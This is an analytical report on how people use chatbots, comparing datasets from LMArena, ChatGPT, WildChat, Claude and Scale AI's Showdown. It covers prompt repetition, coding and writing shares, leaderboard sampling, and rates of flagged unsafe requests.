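Zheng and colleagues describe most Arena users as hobbyists and researchers who want to test the latest models, and warn that students and other everyday users may ask for different things. Chiang and colleagues expected people who voted up to early 2024 to be a similar group. Both descriptions are impressions, since the site did not record visitors' age or occupation. The best available way to check them is to compare Arena prompts with what people ask elsewhere.

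### Testers and repeated prompts

The site's design appeals to enthusiasts. LMArena reports that visitors want to use the best models often and be among the first to try new ones, so it shows both kinds more often in battles. Someone who only needs an email rewritten has little reason to read two answers and vote. Free access to expensive models could also attract people with ordinary work to do, though no one can count them from the public logs.

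Many first-time visitors say hello, which LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) gives as a reason for filtering out very common prompts. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* later measured prompt repetition in 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. The analysts compared the prompts' embeddings by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and counted prompts as duplicates if the similarity was at least 0.7. They chose this threshold by reading examples.

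About 75% of each day's prompts had no near match from any earlier day. Variations on "hi" made up 2.1% of the data. Users also repeated favourite tests, such as asking how many r's are in "strawberry". That prompt was common in the week of 8 August, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o.

Visitors also send the same prompt several times in a day to see how different pairs of models handle it. Counting these same-day matches lowers the share of new prompts. The post gives 65% once as the share already seen and once as the share that is unique, but only the second fits its other figures. If 65% are unique, 35% are repeats, and 60% of those came from the user who had sent the earlier prompt, or 21% of all prompts. Removing these same-user repeats leaves 65 unique prompts out of 79, or 82%, close to the 80% in the post. If 65% were repeats, the same calculation would give 57%.

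About a fifth of the prompts came from people re-running their own question. If programmers do this more than other visitors, coding's share of battles is higher than its share of distinct questions. New prompts are useful for ranking models because developers can't train on questions that nobody has asked yet, but a new prompt can still be a test, and a riddle that someone invents to trip up two models counts towards the 75%.

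### Which models people meet

The mix of models has changed a great deal since 2023, when Vicuna-13B handled almost half of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million battles and audited 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Proprietary models had the largest share of battles throughout, between 54.3% and 70.1%. They estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the site's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

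Their main complaint is that the leaderboard is unfair because some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience.

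Unequal sampling probably distorts topic shares less than it distorts rankings, because visitors to a battle write their opening prompt without knowing which models will answer. But Singh and colleagues also found signs that Arena data is distinctive. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

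The data still has advantages over company reports. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, point out that OpenAI and Anthropic release only summary statistics, which outside researchers can't re-analyse. Zeng and colleagues could study how users mistreat chatbots only because they had the text of the conversations. The Arena also covers models from dozens of developers, whereas a company's report describes its own customers.

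### What people ask ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, used OpenAI's own traffic. They drew a random sample of about 1.1 million consumer conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the summary site Empirical Economics of AI. A language model then sorted messages into 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. David Deming, one of the researchers, writes in the newsletter forklightning that they chose this compromise because a single message often lacks context, but some people use one never-ending conversation for everything.

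Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29% of messages, and programming made up 4.2%. According to United Nations University, information seeking rose from 14% to 24% over a year and writing fell from 36% to 24%, though Deming gives 34% as the starting point for writing.

OpenAI now updates these figures regularly, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports 28.1% for practical advice and 4.6% for coding help. The coding figure probably covers OpenAI's whole "technical help" group, which also includes maths and data analysis. If so, programming alone is below 4.6%. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports that information seeking makes up about one message in five, a smaller rise than earlier data showed.

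### Why the Arena's coding share is six times higher

Coding accounted for 25.78% of Arena votes in 2025, compared with 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. The gap could come from differences in the audience, the product, the definition of coding, or the unit counted (votes or messages), or from the Arena's overlapping labels.

LMArena records whether a conversation involves code, while OpenAI's classifier labels only the main thing the user wants. A student's request to explain a Python loop might count as coding on the Arena and as tutoring on ChatGPT. But this difference could explain the whole gap only if 84% of the Arena's coding votes fell under other topics in OpenAI's scheme, which seems far too many.

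Topic shares depend on whether a study counts conversations or messages, because conversations on some topics run longer. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) found that tutoring conversations in the Australian part of WildChat averaged 3.13 turns and translation conversations 1.35. Counting messages instead of conversations would therefore multiply the ratio of tutoring to translation by 2.3.

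Still, counting whole conversations instead of messages is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap in programming's share. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied OpenAI's topics to 202,590 whole conversations donated by 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Programming's share was highest in India, at 7.6%. The donors did paid online work and two thirds were men, so they don't represent their countries, but their programming share is much closer to ChatGPT's than to the Arena's.

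Researchers could test the effects of the definition, the unit and the overlap together by running OpenAI's classifier on every user message in LMArena's July 2025 release. OpenAI has published the classifier's instructions, and using it on both sites would make their figures comparable. Most of any remaining gap would come from the audience and the product, which are harder to separate because the Arena data contains so little about its users.

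*Adopt ≠ Adapt* suggests how large that remainder could be by applying the same labels to two products. Among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the most active, the shares were closer, at 13.1% and 8.9%. Like the Arena, WildChat offers free access to people willing to share their chats, so a similar difference between Arena and ChatGPT users is plausible. That difference would explain much of the sixfold gap, but not all of it.

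### Three coding shares for WildChat

Estimates of WildChat's coding share depend on who classifies the conversations. In 2024 the *Washington Post* classified 458 WildChat conversations by hand: 21% were creative writing and role-play, 18% homework and 7% coding. Because the sample is small, the coding figure has a margin of error of just over two percentage points.

Ma and colleagues applied OpenAI's topics to 37,845 Australian conversations and classified 6.07% as programming and 33.17% as writing. Both coding figures are less than half of the 14.5% in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. Different definitions may explain much of the gap, but the three studies also cover different parts of the dataset.

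The Australian shares are unstable as well. Self-expression, which includes small talk, role-play and personal reflection, rose from 13.72% of conversations in December 2024 to 60.07% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues suggest people broadened their use as they became familiar with ChatGPT. Some of the rise may be real, since Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that the share of expressive conversations grew among their donors, though only to about a fifth. WildChat's few very heavy users could account for the rest.

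### Claude and Showdown

Claude's users ask about code more often than ChatGPT's. In Anthropic's 2024 Clio study, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10% of conversations, and business strategy and operations made up nearly 6%. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's later Economic Index drew on a million conversations from August 2025, and describes Claude as heavily used for coding and business automation. Fortune (2025) puts coding at 36% for Claude and 4.2% for ChatGPT.

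That comparison exaggerates the difference because, as Deming notes in forklightning, Anthropic classifies only messages it can match to a job task, while the ChatGPT study covers all messages. Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* puts coding at 33% of Claude's work-related conversations. Technical help makes up about 10% of ChatGPT's work messages. In this closer comparison, Claude's share is a little over three times ChatGPT's, not eight or nine times.

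Showdown, the data company Scale AI's rival to the Arena, falls in between. Its users chat with a model of their choice, and the app occasionally asks them to compare the model's answer with another's. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (Scale AI, 2025) gives each prompt a single label and puts coding at 12.4%, about half the Arena's share. Scale AI sees no strong skew towards enthusiasts, since users with fewer than 20 battles account for 95.3% of the total. But the users are Scale AI's own contributors, who get free access to the models. Their median age is 31, and 88.6% are college-educated.

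Their jobs make a large difference to what they ask. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, matched 583,043 opening prompts from the same app to users' job titles. Software engineers used 71% of their prompts to solve problems, and 77.5% of those problems concerned technology and software, so such problems made up 55% of everything they asked. If engineers sent a third of a site's prompts, their technology and software problems would make up 18% of its traffic. But roughly 70% of the technology questions came from people outside software, data and IT jobs.

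### What consumer figures leave out

Developers increasingly use AI through agents, which write and run code in the developers' own tools, or through programming interfaces (APIs), which connect a model to other software. The Decoder reports that the ChatGPT study excludes API traffic, business accounts, minors, logged-out users and people who opted out of training. The newer Signals data leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI acknowledges that the data therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use.

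Technical help fell from nearly 12% of messages in the consumer ChatGPT app to 5% in the year to mid-2025. Work and other messages were nearly equal in number at the start of roughly the same period. Work messages then grew 3.4-fold and other messages eightfold, so total traffic grew almost sixfold. The number of technical messages therefore more than doubled, even though their share fell.

The same caution applies to work in general. Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) reports that work has fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests, but some of that work may have moved to business accounts and agents. New features also shift the shares. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that creating, analysing and finding images and other media had reached 7.8% of messages after an image model came out in April 2026.

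Arena's text-chat data has a similar gap because it doesn't include coding requests people make inside their own tools. SWE-chat covers coding assistants, but it has only about 62,000 prompts.

### Unsafe rates elsewhere

Zhao and colleagues ran two detectors over the original WildChat data, and at least one of them flagged 10.46% of user messages. OpenAI's moderation classifier alone flagged 6.05%, compared with 3.65% of English user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat may contain more unsafe requests, but it also covers many languages, and the two studies may have used different versions of the classifier. The *Washington Post* judged about 7% of its hand-sorted conversations to be sexual, roughly twice the 3.4% that the classifier flagged as sexual in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

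*sharetrawl* (2026) is a collection of 244,484 conversations that people published as links from ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and other chatbots. One language model screened the conversations, and a stronger one scored those that might be harmful. Together they flagged 6.15%. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 5.4% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, because 84% of the flagged conversations carry a label for misinformation, a category that the LMSYS-Chat-1M flags don't include. Only 0.8% of all conversations in *sharetrawl* have a sexual flag.

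Of the same two million messages in the collection, a detector called Detoxify flagged 1.69% and Meta's Llama Guard flagged 4.80%, at the thresholds the maintainers chose.

Rates differ between chatbots too, from 2.28% of conversations for Perplexity to 10.37% for Grok. Grok conversations make up a third of the collection, and without them the overall rate would be 4.1%. The maintainers warn that people share what is funny or outrageous, so these rates don't represent each chatbot's ordinary traffic. The ChatGPT study, by contrast, excludes banned accounts, so an unsafe rate calculated from its sample would probably be too low.

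The table compares the main studies. A blank cell means that there is no comparable figure.

| Source | Period | Unit | Coding share | Writing share | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, LMSYS-Chat-1M | April–August 2023 | conversation | | | 5.4% |
| LMArena | up to July 2025 | first vote in a session | 25.78% | 11.65% (creative only) | |
| Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT | May 2024–June 2025 | message | 4.2% | 28.1% | |
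| Rijo, ChatGPT | September 2026 | message | 4.6% (probably all technical help) | 21% | |
| Fortune, Claude | August 2025 | conversation matched to a job task | 36% | | |
| Scale AI, Showdown | up to September 2025 | prompt | 12.4% | | |
| *Washington Post*, WildChat | published 2024 | conversation | 7% | 21% (creative, with role-play) | about 7% (sexual only) |
| Ma and colleagues, Australian WildChat | April 2023–July 2025 | conversation | 6.07% | 33.17% | |
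| *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, WildChat | April 2023–July 2025 | conversation, least active users | 14.5% | 21.6% (creative only) | |
| *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Bing Copilot | | conversation, least active users | 5.1% | 3.5% (creative only) | |
| Zhao and colleagues, WildChat | 2023–2024 | user message | | | 10.46% (either detector) |
| *sharetrawl* | 2022–September 2026 | conversation | | | 6.15% |
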